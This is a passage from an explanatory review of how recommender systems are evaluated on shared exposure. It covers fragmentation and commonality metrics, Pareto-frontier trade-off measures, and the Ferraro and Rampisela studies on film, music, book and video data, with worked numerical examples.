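In 2022 a team with some of the same members proposed a different formula. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, wanted several measures of news diversity to share one scale from 0 to 1. They turn each list into a distribution over stories, in which an article at rank k has a weight of 1/k and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two users' distributions, P and Q:

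JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where M = (P + Q)/2

H is the entropy from the formula above, applied to stories. The divergence is 0 when two users have the same distribution, because mixing them adds no entropy, and 1 when they share no stories. The score is the divergence's square root, which behaves like an ordinary distance. The better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit, and its value depends on which user comes first.

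The formulas can give considerably different results. Suppose Maria's top stories are a strike, an election and a flood, in that order, and s is 0.8. For lists this short, the RBO weights need rescaling to add up to 1.

| Tom's stories, in order | Jaccard overlap | Fragmentation (1 − RBO) | Fragmentation (RADio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, election, football | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Election, strike, football | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
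| Three other stories | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping Tom's top two stories changes the RBO version of the fragmentation score a lot, but RADio's version only slightly. A single unshared story at rank 3 hardly affects the RBO version, but is enough to put RADio's above 0.4. A fragmentation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

RADio scores also depend on the settings. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found that weighting by rank helped separate recommenders that otherwise looked alike, and that scores settled after about ten articles because the weights fall steeply. But *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) and *Informfully Recommenders* both switch the rank weights off, so their RADio scores are not comparable with the originals. Different systems can also have similar scores. On the Microsoft News data, six recommenders, including a random one, all had fragmentation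 scores between 0.88 and 0.94.

RADio can also score a user's list without comparing it to another user's. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) applied it to frames, the angles from which articles present an issue, such as economics or morality. They compared the frames in each user's recommendations with those in the user's reading history and in the whole collection. Both comparisons produce a "diversity" score from 0 to 1, but they don't measure shared exposure because they don't involve other users.

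### Deciding what counts as the same story

Both versions of fragmentation depend on software that groups articles by story, so grouping errors affect the score. To measure this effect, Polimeno and colleagues used 1,394 American news articles that people had already sorted into ten major stories, such as a dam disaster in Brazil and a vote on abortion in Ireland. They tuned the software on three stories and tested it on the other seven. They then simulated 1,000 readers with seven articles each and calculated fragmentation (1 − RBO), first with the human labels and then with the automatic groupings.

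| How articles were grouped into stories | All readers follow the same stories | Groups of readers follow separate stories | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Word counts with graph-based clustering (the original method) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sentence embeddings with hierarchical clustering | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Sentence embeddings with density-based clustering | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
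| Word counts with density-based clustering | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The original method could barely distinguish a population that shared every story from one split into separate audiences. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, did much better. Even so, the method the researchers judged best overall gave a fragmentation of 0.31 where the true value was zero. It often confused coverage of the WikiLeaks trials with coverage of the Facebook privacy scandal and of a data breach at the credit agency Equifax, all of which involved leaked information.

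In the last row, the software divided the news too finely, splitting 1,031 articles into 868 "stories", so hardly any two readers seemed to share one. Another method put almost everything into a single story and so measured almost no fragmentation in any population. People who define stories by hand must also choose how broad to make them. Two readers who follow different hearings in the same trial share a story only if the definition is broad enough to cover both hearings.

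Polimeno and colleagues conclude that the scores are suitable only for comparisons. An evaluator can say that one group of users has a more fragmented news supply than another, but not that a score of 0.3 is low.

### Commonality, step by step

Fragmentation can be zero even if the weather forecast is the only thing everyone shares. The commonality measure instead starts from a category that an editor wants everyone to know. Ferraro and colleagues build the measure up from one user's list.

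Take a category g of four West African films, two of which appear in Maria's list, at ranks 2 and 5. The recall of the category at rank k is the share of its films that she has passed by then:

R(k) = (films from g in the top k) / (all films in g)

This is 0 at rank 1, 0.25 at ranks 2 to 4, and 0.50 from rank 5 onwards. Nobody knows where Maria will stop, so the next step weights each value by the probability p(k) that she stops at that rank. The result is her familiarity with the category:

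F = p(1)R(1) + p(2)R(2) + p(3)R(3) + …

With γ at 0.8, Maria stops between ranks 2 and 4 with probability 0.39 and reaches rank 5 or beyond with probability 0.41. Her familiarity is 0.39 × 0.25 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.30. Familiarity also equals the average exposure of the category's films, which is quicker to compute for long lists. Maria sees one film with probability 0.80, another with probability 0.41 and the other two hardly ever, so the average is again 0.30.

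This calculation assumes that all users browse just one list and start with no knowledge of the category, even those who have watched West African cinema for years.

Ferraro and colleagues then treat F as the probability that the user has become familiar with the category. If users browse independently, the probability that all m of them become familiar with it is the product of their individual probabilities:

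C = F(1) × F(2) × … × F(m)

This product is the commonality of the system for that category. Multiplying penalises inequality between users, which averaging ignores:

| | Maria's familiarity | Tom's familiarity | Mean | Commonality (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| System B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

An average rates the two systems equally. Commonality favours system B, where Tom knows the category as well as Maria does.

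With thousands of users the product becomes too small for a computer to store in the usual way. If each of the 6,040 users in the film data had a familiarity of 0.5, commonality would be about 10 to the power of −1,818. Evaluators therefore use its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log C = log F(1) + log F(2) + … + log F(m)

The logarithm ranks systems in the same order as the product. The m-th root of C is easier to interpret, since it is the geometric mean of the users' familiarities, which is 0.26 for system A and 0.40 for system B. The root also makes populations of different sizes easier to compare, because the raw product shrinks with every extra user.

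### What the product does to a neglected user

If system B had a third user whose list contained no West African films, its commonality would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0 = 0. A system that gave all three users a familiarity of only 0.01 would score higher. Ferraro and colleagues call their approach "very conservative" for this reason, but they see this as an advantage because a system can't score well by leaving some people out.

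When a user's familiarity is very low but not zero, the effect on commonality depends on the number of users. Cutting one person's familiarity from 0.4 to 0.0004 divides the product by 1,000. With two users, the other user's familiarity cannot rise enough to offset this. With 1,000 users, a rise of about 0.7% in the familiarity of each of the other 999 is enough. On a large service, commonality therefore falls to zero if any user's familiarity is zero, but small gains among other users can offset a few people seeing almost nothing from the category.

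### A shared category without a shared film

Suppose Tom's list has the other two West African films, also at ranks 2 and 5. His familiarity is 0.30, like Maria's, and commonality is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Commonality would be the same if he had her two films at those ranks. The formula uses only the number of films from the category and their positions, so it measures shared familiarity with a category rather than shared items.

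That may be enough for Hall's purposes, but people who want a film in common to talk about need a narrower category. An editor could define a category that contains only one film. Familiarity would then equal that film's exposure, and commonality would be the probability that every user sees it.

The size of a category also limits the score. With γ at 0.8, a user sees about five films on average, so familiarity with a category of 400 films cannot exceed 5/400, or about 0.01, even if every film in the list belongs to it. For a category of four films the limit is 0.74. Fairness measures usually avoid this problem by using a category's share of the list, but they don't show how much of the category a user has seen. Half the films in a list could be by women, and the list would still include only a tiny fraction of all films by women.

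### Combining several categories

Differences in size cause trouble when an evaluator wants one score for several categories. In their 2022 paper, Ferraro and colleagues took the mean of the commonality values, and warned that one category could be exponentially larger than the rest and dominate it. Here are two invented systems:

| | Female directors | West Africa | Central Asia | Mean | Borda score |
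|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁵ | 10⁻⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| System Y | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

System X has the higher mean only because of the films by women, although system Y does far better in the other two categories. From 2023 the researchers instead used a Borda count, a method borrowed from voting. They rank the systems separately in each category, give 1 point to the best, 2 to the next and so on, and add up the points. The system with the lowest total wins, in this case system Y. An editor who cares more about some categories can give them extra weight.

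The Borda count ignores the size of a system's lead. It also depends on which systems are compared, so adding a third system can change the order of the other two. A developer can use it to choose among candidates, but not to track whether one service is improving from year to year. The separate logarithms for each category are better for tracking improvement.

Missing labels were a smaller problem. When Ferraro and colleagues deleted category labels from their data, the order of the systems by commonality changed only slightly, because the gaps affected every system.

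### Common ground or homogenisation

Researchers disagree about whether heavy overlap between two users' lists is good. Yang and colleagues call a rise in this overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, "homogenization" and treat it as a symptom of an information cocoon, in which recommenders gradually narrow what people see by learning from their reactions to earlier recommendations. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe high overlap in news stories as a sign of a common public sphere.

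A popularity ranking that gives everyone the same list has zero fragmentation, which is the best possible score for a newspaper with a participatory mission. Yang and colleagues, however, would give it the worst possible score for overlap between users and close to the worst for concentration. Targets can also change within one research group. In 2020 Vrijenhoek and colleagues wanted low fragmentation for recommenders based on critical theory, but the table of targets in their 2022 paper leaves that entry blank.

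Part of the disagreement is about how overlap comes about. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, shoppers' lists converge unintentionally because the system keeps retraining on its own results. Editors who put election coverage at the top of every reader's page create overlap on purpose. The Jaccard index cannot distinguish the two cases.

High overlap also does not guarantee commonality. If every user gets the same ten popular films and none of them is West African, the Jaccard index is 1 but commonality for West African film is 0.

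The choice between overlap and breadth is also less stark than the opposing labels suggest. Consider a service with a million users, 10,000 films and ten places in each list. It could show the same ten films to everyone, deal out all the films evenly, or reserve two places for films that everyone gets and deal out the rest evenly:

| Policy | Films two users share, on average | Mean Jaccard | Coverage | Gini | Effective number |
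|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ten films for everyone | 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 10 |
| All films dealt out evenly | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 100% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Two common films, the rest dealt out evenly | 2 | 0.11 | 100% | 0.20 | 50 |

With two common films, any two people have something to talk about, and every film still reaches an audience. The effective number of films drops from 10,000 to 50, but the Gini coefficient rises only to 0.20. The same policy could therefore look like a failure or a success depending on which figure an evaluator reports.

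## How the size of a trade-off is measured

The claim that accuracy conflicts with shared exposure can mean that, among existing recommenders, the accurate ones tend to do badly on shared exposure. An evaluator can check this by scoring and ranking those systems. The claim can also mean that any recommender, however well designed, must give up some accuracy to improve shared exposure. Checking this requires working out the best results that any recommender could achieve.

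A trade-off measured across existing recommenders may not be inherent to the goals themselves. Developers built most of these systems for accuracy, so a poor social score may only show that they weren't designed to achieve a good one. Ferraro and colleagues found that commonality tends to fall as ranking utility rises, but they present this as a trade-off for someone choosing among existing systems. They expect that algorithms designed with commonality in mind could score much better on it and still be accurate.

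### Comparing the order of existing systems

Kendall's τ, the usual statistic for existing systems, measures how far two scores put the same systems in the same order. The evaluator takes every pair of systems and checks whether both scores favour the same one:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

It runs from 1, when the two orders match, down to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Here are four invented recommenders:

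| Recommender | NDCG | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.40 |

NDCG ranks the four systems, from best to worst, P, Q, R, S, while the social score ranks them R, S, Q, P. Of the six pairs of systems, only R and S are in the same order in both rankings. The other five pairs are reversed, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

Kendall's τ uses only the order of the systems, so it does not measure how much of one goal an operator gives up to gain more of the other. Replacing P with R would lose only 5% of NDCG and give five times the social score, even though a τ of −0.67 looks like a serious conflict. If R's NDCG were 0.11 instead of 0.38, the same switch would reduce NDCG by nearly three-quarters, and τ would still be −0.67.

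τ also depends on which systems are tested. Adding a fifth recommender that comes last on both scores adds four pairs on which the scores agree, which raises τ from −0.67 to 0 even though the original four systems have not changed. With only four systems, τ would also be −0.67 or lower by chance one time in six if the two scores were unrelated.

An evaluator also cannot infer one τ from two others. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) give an example with three orderings of four systems, BACD, ABCD and ACBD. ABCD has a τ of 0.67 with each of the other two, but they have a τ of only 0.33 with each other. A diversity score could therefore agree fairly well with both accuracy and commonality even if those two agreed much less with each other.

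### What the best possible system would give up

To find out how much ranking utility a social goal requires giving up, an evaluator has to compare all the available options, including ones that no existing system has chosen. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier. A system on the frontier can improve one objective only by giving up some of another.

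Suppose Maria's list has room for two of four films. Film A has a relevance of 0.9 and a social value of 0, B has 0.8 and 0, C has 0.7 and 1, and D has 0.2 and 1. Adding up the values gives six possible lists:

| List | Utility | Social value | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1.7 | 0 | Yes |
| A + C | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| B + C | 1.5 | 1 | No, A + C dominates it |
| A + D | 1.1 | 1 | No, A + C dominates it |
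| B + D | 1.0 | 1 | No, A + C dominates it |
| C + D | 0.9 | 2 | Yes |

Moving from A + B to A + C gains one unit of social value and lowers utility from 1.7 to 1.6, a loss of 6%. Moving from A + B to C + D gains two units and lowers utility to 0.9, a loss of 47%. The first unit lowers utility only slightly because Maria likes C almost as much as B, the film it replaces, but the second replaces her favourite film, A, with D, which she hardly wants to see. Both percentages describe the same four films, so a percentage loss means little unless the gain in social value is reported with it.

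Now suppose only three recommenders exist, and they choose A + B, B + D and C + D. Their order by utility is the reverse of their order by social value, so τ is −1. But an engineer could build a fourth that chooses A + C and gains the first unit of social value while losing 6% of utility. Among the three existing systems, any that offers social value loses at least 41%.

In the example, each film has a fixed social value, so an evaluator can work out the frontier for Maria alone. With shared exposure, the value of showing her a film depends on whether Tom sees it too, so the evaluator has to consider everyone's lists together. The same is true of fairness to items, meaning how evenly a service spreads its recommendations. Rampisela and colleagues calculate that there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items out of 100 for a single user. Checking them all at 100,000 a minute would take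 more than 300 years, and each further user multiplies the number of combinations. Researchers therefore have to approximate the frontier.

### Turning a frontier into one number

The most direct summary is the utility lost in reaching a stated level of social value, such as one unit. It is easy to understand, but someone has to choose the level. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) leaves the choice to a human decision maker, who picks from a varied set of recommendation policies.

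Another approach is to put a value on the social goal and add it to utility. If one unit of social value is worth 0.3 units of utility, A + B scores 1.7, A + C scores 1.9 and C + D scores 1.5. A + C scores highest for any value between 0.1 and 0.7, so an operator only needs to know that the value lies in that range to choose it.

To compare whole frontiers, researchers often use hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area that the frontier dominates. *Momentum-based Gradient Methods in Multi-Objective Recommendation* (2020) measures this area from the origin. For Maria's lists it is 2.5, with 1.6 from the first unit of social value and 0.9 from the second. An algorithm that offered only A + B and C + D would score 1.8. Offering good compromises raises hypervolume, but A + B adds nothing to it, because a list with no social value covers no area. Some other summaries don't take compromises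 into account. *HiMARS* (2026) warns that an algorithm with just two solutions, one very accurate and one very diverse, can score high on the spread of its frontier without offering any balanced list.

A third family of scores measures distance from an ideal called the utopia point, which combines the best value of each objective. Here that means a utility of 1.7 and a social value of 2. No single list achieves both, so the frontier option closest to the utopia point counts as the best compromise. In *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, Paparella, Anelli and Nardini (2023) proposed a method of this kind after finding no well-recognised way to choose a point on the frontier.

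For Maria, which point is closest to utopia depends on the units. On the original scales, it is C + D, at a distance of 0.80, compared with 1.00 for A + C. If the evaluator rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1 across the frontier, A + C is closest, at 0.52, and C + D is at a distance of 1.

### Distance to the frontier

Rampisela and colleagues object that a utopia point may be unattainable, and measure distance to a point on the frontier instead. Rampisela (2025) introduced the method in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*. It works as follows:

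1. An algorithm builds the most relevant lists it can from the test data, using the items each user is known to have liked.
2. It takes the item that appears in the most lists and replaces it, in one user's list, with an item that nobody has been shown or, failing that, the one shown least. It prefers users who would like the replacement.
3. It repeats this until exposure is as even as possible, recording relevance and fairness along the way. The best combinations form the frontier.
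4. The evaluator picks a reference point part of the way along the frontier. A weight α sets how far, from 0 at the most relevant end to 1 at the fairest.
5. Each real recommender's score is the straight-line distance from its own relevance and fairness to the reference point. A shorter distance is better.

With α at 0.5, the reference point for Maria's lists is A + C, the option nearest to halfway along the frontier. Of the three existing recommenders, the one that chooses B + D scores best, at a distance of 0.6 from that point. The ones that choose A + B and C + D are 1.0 and 1.2 away, although both of their lists are on the frontier and B + D is not. Because the score measures closeness to a chosen balance, a recommender on the frontier that strikes a different balance can score worse than one off the frontier.

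In the 2026 study, Rampisela and colleagues tested how robust this method is. They trained four recommenders on six datasets covering music, films, videos, jokes and beauty products. They ran each recommender alone and with each of three re-rankers that spread exposure more evenly, which gave 16 systems per dataset. They computed distances for 12 pairs of measures, such as NDCG and the Gini coefficient.

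On every dataset, the most relevant system and the fairest system were different. However, the ideal frontiers sometimes showed little conflict between relevance and fairness. On the video data, the system with the highest NDCG scored 0.038 and had a Gini coefficient of 0.966, which means its exposure was extremely uneven. The system with the most even exposure had a Gini coefficient of 0.235 and an NDCG of 0.011. Switching from the first system to the second would reduce NDCG by 71%, but the ideal frontier for the same data came close to the best possible score on both measures at once.

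The frontier assumes perfect knowledge of what each user liked in the test data, and the best real system fell far short of that, so the result doesn't mean an engineer could increase fairness without losing ranking utility. It does show that the trade-off seen when choosing among the 16 systems is a poor guide to what the data allow.

To check the approximation, the researchers took 100 samples from each dataset, with at most five users and five items, and worked out every possible set of three-item lists. At least 93% of the approximate frontiers matched the true ones exactly, and the rest were mostly close. This check isn't feasible on a full dataset, so the accuracy of the large frontiers is extrapolated from these small samples.

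The researchers also compared the distance score with a plain average of relevance and fairness. The top-scoring system differed between the two in 29% of cases, and in 44% when the relevance measure took rank into account. For a more controlled test, they built 11 artificial systems per dataset. The first gave every user an ideal list, and each later system gave irrelevant items to another tenth of the users. In this test, the top-scoring system differed in 74% of cases. Five existing measures that combine fairness and relevance did not reliably match the distance score either.

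These disagreements are evidence against the alternatives only if distance to the frontier is already the right standard. A more independent test compared the rankings with two simple counts, the number of relevant items recommended and the number of different items recommended. On four of the six datasets, the average tended to follow one of these counts more closely than the distance score did, which suggests that a single goal can dominate the average more easily. The distance score's advantage was modest, and it reversed on the other two datasets.

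If the evaluator adds up the gaps in relevance and fairness instead of measuring the straight-line distance, the ranking is the same as with the plain average. The weight α mattered on some datasets but had almost no effect where the frontier was short or the systems' relevance scores were nearly equal. Computing a full frontier took between half a minute and 14 hours, but using only six points along it gave almost the same ranking.

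All of this concerns how evenly exposure is spread across items. When lists have a fixed length, more even exposure tends to reduce the overlap between users' lists. An evaluator could apply the same method to commonality or fragmentation, but would need a new algorithm to find the frontier, because the existing one replaces the items that many users share.

### Scales that cannot be compared

Averaging relevance and fairness scores can mislead when one score varies more than the other. Rampisela and colleagues give the example of three systems with relevance scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 and fairness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.52, 0.565 and 0.61, so they rank the systems in the same order as fairness alone. A difference of 0.01 in relevance might matter more to users than one of 0.1 in fairness, but the fairness difference counts ten times as much in the average.

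Social measures often have different ranges. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of measures of isolation, lists one that runs from −1 to 1, another from −0.5 to 0.5, and an entropy whose maximum depends on the number of topics. Commonality is an extreme case. If familiarity rose from 0.4 to 0.5 for all 6,040 users in the film data, the base-10 logarithm of commonality would rise by about 585, while NDCG can never change by more than 1.

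Rescaling gives the scores a common range, but it doesn't determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. Percentage changes don't determine this either. A + B has no social value, so Maria's first unit of it is an infinite percentage increase.

### List length

A longer list has more room for items that serve a social goal, so the cost of the same amount of social value falls. This is what happens with Maria's four films:

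| Films in the list | Utility of the most relevant list | Cost of one unit of social value | Cost of two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 22% | Impossible |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6% | 47% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0% | 0% |

If the list has three places, the most relevant list already includes film C, so the first unit requires no loss of utility. With four places, every film fits, so there is no choice to make. A study that scores the top 100 items may therefore find almost no conflict, even if the service's users see only the first five. Rampisela and colleagues used ten-item lists in all their tests on the full datasets, so their results don't show how much list length affects a frontier computed from real data.

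### Missing labels

Offline tests count a relevant but unlabelled item as a miss, and *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this biases results systematically rather than just adding noise. The bias can exaggerate how much utility is lost by pursuing a social goal. Suppose Maria has never come across film C, so the data record its relevance as 0 instead of 0.7. The smallest loss of utility for one unit of social value then appears to be 35%, from choosing A + D, instead of 6%. For two units, it appears to be 88%. Under-represented films are probably more likely to lack labels, because fewer people have had the chance to rate them.

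Missing labels can also make a trade-off look smaller than it is. In the video data from the 2026 study, the typical user had at most six relevant videos in the test set, but each list had ten places. The ideal lists could fill the spare places with rarely shown videos without lowering NDCG. If users would have enjoyed other videos that they never came across, filling those places with rarely shown videos could have made the lists less useful to them in a way that NDCG did not measure.

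The errors can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Parajuli and colleagues repeated their film test on data from the Chinese video service Kuaishou, where 1,411 users had been shown nearly all of 3,327 videos. They compared the ranking of 123 model configurations on this data with the rankings from ordinary, incomplete data. Kendall's τ was negative for every test design they tried, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. They suggest this may be partly because they treated viewing time as a rating and could not split the data by date. Still, if an offline test can rank systems largely in reverse order of how well they serve users, a correlation between its accuracy scores and a social score could have the wrong sign.

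### Frontiers estimated from old data

An earlier recommender chose what people saw, so the log contains the most evidence about popular items near the top of the list and the least about items the recommender rarely showed. Those are often the items a social goal would promote, so the estimated frontier is least reliable where social value is highest. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) notes that such biases can make offline results differ from those of live A/B tests.

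The way researchers split data into training and test sets also affects the frontier. The video and joke datasets in the 2026 study had no dates, so Rampisela and colleagues split them at random. This spread the test items widely over the catalogue, so the most relevant lists already shared exposure fairly evenly. That is one reason those frontiers were so short. A split by date might have produced a longer frontier and a larger apparent conflict.

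Even a frontier estimated from complete and recent data would reflect people's tastes at only one moment. If Maria comes to like West African films after seeing a few, promoting them will reduce ranking utility less next year than it does now, but if she tires of them, the loss will grow. Researchers cannot tell which will happen from a log of what she watched before the ranking changed.

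## What happens when accurate recommenders are scored on social goals

In 2022 Ferraro and colleagues found that more accurate film recommenders tended to score worse on commonality, the probability that every user becomes familiar with a chosen category. A year later they extended the test to music and books and changed how they combined categories. The conflict between accuracy and commonality shrank by more than half for films and did not appear for music or books. Later tests on news also gave mixed results.

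### The film test

The film ratings came from MovieLens-1M, a standard research collection. All the ranked lists came from other researchers, who had produced them with some twenty algorithms. Ferraro and colleagues counted a film as relevant if the user had rated it 4 or 5. They took each film's country, original language and keywords, and the director's gender, from The Movie Database, an online catalogue.

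The researchers built their under-represented categories from this information. The categories included female directors, independent film, language, region, and films with the keywords "LGBT" and "transgender". The researchers checked by hand whether the keywords were reliable.

They then averaged each algorithm's commonality across all categories, ranked the algorithms by this average, and used Kendall's τ to compare that ranking with the rankings from six existing measures.

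| Measure | What it rewards | τ with commonality | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | Relevant films near the top | −0.45 | Yes |
| Reciprocal rank | A first relevant film as high as possible | −0.50 | Yes |
| α-NDCG | Relevant films from varied categories | −0.53 | Yes |
| Intent-aware reciprocal rank | An early relevant film for each of a user's interests | −0.51 | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Equal chances across groups for films that users like | 0.23 | No |
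| Statistical parity | Equal chances across groups for all films | 0.11 | No |

The coefficients for accuracy are consistent with a test of 21 algorithms, or 210 pairs. NDCG and commonality rank 58 of those pairs in the same order and 152 in opposite orders. A developer who always picked the more accurate algorithm would therefore get the lower commonality in 72% of pairs.

Choosing a recommender by α-NDCG or intent-aware reciprocal rank would not have improved commonality, although both measures are meant to reward diversity. They count only films the user is known to like, so they mostly follow accuracy. The two fairness measures showed no clear relationship with commonality.

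BPRMF, a matrix factorisation method, was the most accurate algorithm but had very low mean commonality. Random ranking had the lowest NDCG and much higher commonality than BPRMF. SVD (singular value decomposition) had the highest commonality, even though it is also a personalised method that factorises the ratings table. Its lists were less accurate than BPRMF's.

Ferraro and colleagues also broke the scores down by category for BPRMF, random ranking and popularity ranking. They contradict themselves in describing the results, saying that popularity ranking came first for female directors and North African films, but also that random ranking came first everywhere except South America. Either way, a ranking that ignores personal taste came first in nearly every category.

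### Why a random shuffle scores well

Commonality multiplies users' familiarities, so a system does badly if it gives some users almost nothing from a category. An accurate recommender does this routinely, because it shows West African films to people who already watch them and hardly ever to anyone else. Popularity and random rankings treat all users more or less alike. Here is an invented example with four users, two of whom are fans of West African film:

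| | Familiarity of each fan | Familiarity of each other user | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate recommender | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Random shuffle | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The random shuffle has the higher commonality, although its users see 25 times less of the category on average.

With the real catalogue, the figures are smaller still. If users look at five films on average, a random ranking of 3,900 films gives each film an exposure of about 0.13%. Average familiarity with any category is therefore also about 0.13%, far too low to count as familiarity in the ordinary sense. Multiplying this across 6,040 users gives a commonality of about 10 to the power of −17,000 at best. Random ranking scored well only relative to systems that scored even worse, so its score is not evidence that random recommendations would give people a common culture. Two users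 given ten random films each would share only 0.026 films on average, or about one film for every 39 pairs of users.

Evaluators who want to know whether users have encountered the films should report average familiarity alongside commonality, because the systems' order on commonality does not show how far they all are from the goal.

The random baseline combined the worst accuracy with good commonality, but it can't by itself explain the negative correlation. Random ranking appears in 20 of the 210 pairs. SVD beat it on both scores, so at least one of those 20 pairs has the same order on both. Even if the other 19 pairs have opposite orders on the two scores, τ would still be −0.40 without random ranking.

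### The same test with music and books

For music, Ferraro and colleagues used Last.fm listening records from 2013 to 2020. Removing users and items with fewer than fifteen listens left 18,711 users and 28,341 items. Their ten categories were eight regions of the world, female artists and non-binary artists. They trained five algorithms on both the original listening data and a yes-or-no version of it, then added popularity and random baselines, for a total of 12 systems.

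The book data came from LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue and rate their books, and covered 7,279 users and 37,232 books. As with films, other researchers had already produced the rankings. The nine categories included African and Latin American books, independent publishing and the environment. About 22% of the books belonged to at least one category, compared with about 10% of the music.

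The researchers also replaced the mean over categories with the Borda count, which gives every category equal influence. A single category can dominate the mean, so the 2022 correlation may reflect only one or two categories.

These are the correlations with commonality when editors promote every item in a category:

| Measure | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | −0.12 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
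| Recall | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| NDCG | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| α-NDCG | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Fairness: disparate exposure | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Fairness: squared difference from equal exposure | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.65 |
| Expected intra-list distance | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Expected profile distance | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

For films, the correlation between commonality and NDCG went from −0.45 to −0.21. The ratings, ranked lists and categories were the same as in 2022, so the Borda count probably accounts for most of the change. The two metrics still ranked film algorithms in opposite orders for more than half of the pairs, but only about 60%. In music, the more accurate systems tended to have higher commonality, and in books there was almost no relationship.

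None of the three NDCG correlations is statistically significant. If accuracy and commonality were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as the one for films would occur about 20% of the time, and the equivalent for books about 67% of the time (assuming a similar number of algorithms). For music, the probability is slightly less than 5%. That would pass the usual 5% test on its own, but the researchers compared commonality with 11 measures and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The music probability is well above the corrected threshold of about 0.45%.

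Such tests also assume that the systems are independent. The 12 music systems include two versions of each of five algorithms, and versions of the same algorithm probably behave alike, so the evidence is weaker than 12 independent systems would provide.

The lack of significance also doesn't prove there is no conflict. With 21 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 in either direction to pass the corrected test, so the film and book tests could easily miss a moderate correlation.

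Ferraro and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the extended study that existing high-utility algorithms underperform on commonality. This may well be right if it means that accurate systems leave a lot of room for improvement. If it means that accurate systems do worse than inaccurate ones, it fits the 2022 film result, but the music result is evidence against it. The three tests used different data, algorithms and categories, so comparing them can't show why the music result was different.

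### A closer link with variety

Two measures correlated closely with commonality in all three fields, and these correlations remain significant after the correction. The first, expected intra-list distance (EILD), is the rank-weighted variety within a user's list. The second, expected profile distance, measures how different the recommended items are from those the user already likes. They ranked between 85% and 93% of pairs of systems in the same order as commonality did.

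The researchers' explanation is that both distances measure how much of the promoted content users see on average, while commonality measures whether everyone sees it at the same time. This fits their mathematical analysis, where they calculate distance from the promoted categories, but in the experiments they calculated it from genres. Another possible explanation is that systems that stay close to a user's past taste keep recommending the same mainstream works, while systems that stray from it also recommend neglected ones. Random lists would do well on all three measures for that reason.

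A developer who has genre labels but no data on directors or countries could use EILD as a rough guide when choosing among existing systems. It would not be a safe target for designing a new one, because a list of five popular Hollywood films from five genres has a high EILD but does nothing to make users more familiar with West African film.

The fairness measures agreed less consistently with commonality. Disparate exposure agreed with it fairly well for films and books, but less well for music. The measure based on squared differences agreed with commonality for music but was strongly opposed to it for books. A team using a fairness measure therefore could not assume that the measure also tracked commonality.

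### Checks on categories, labels and users

The size of a category affects how familiar people can become with it, and the category of female artists in the music data was much larger than the others. Ferraro and colleagues therefore simulated editors who promote only part of a category. In one set of tests, they cut the largest category to between 10% and 90% of its size. In another, they cut all the categories to the same size. They averaged the results over five trials. The two distance measures remained highly correlated with commonality in both sets of tests.

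Deleting category labels barely changed the order of the systems by commonality but had a larger effect on most of the fairness and diversity measures. Accuracy scores were unaffected because they don't use the labels. Labels missing from a real catalogue may do more damage than these simulated deletions, because a catalogue is more likely to lack the director or country of an obscure film than of a famous one. Obscure films are also the ones an editor would want to promote.

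The researchers also recalculated commonality on random samples of 10% to 90% of the users, and report that it is robust to missing users. This is reassuring because a single neglected user can reduce the measure to zero. But a random sample represents only the people in the dataset, and the music data already excluded everyone with fewer than fifteen listens.

### What existing algorithms can't settle

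The film and music algorithms were either built for accuracy or were simple baselines, so their scores don't show what a system designed for commonality could achieve. In the extended study, Ferraro and colleagues raised the commonality of existing rankings by interleaving promoted films, which gradually lowered NDCG.

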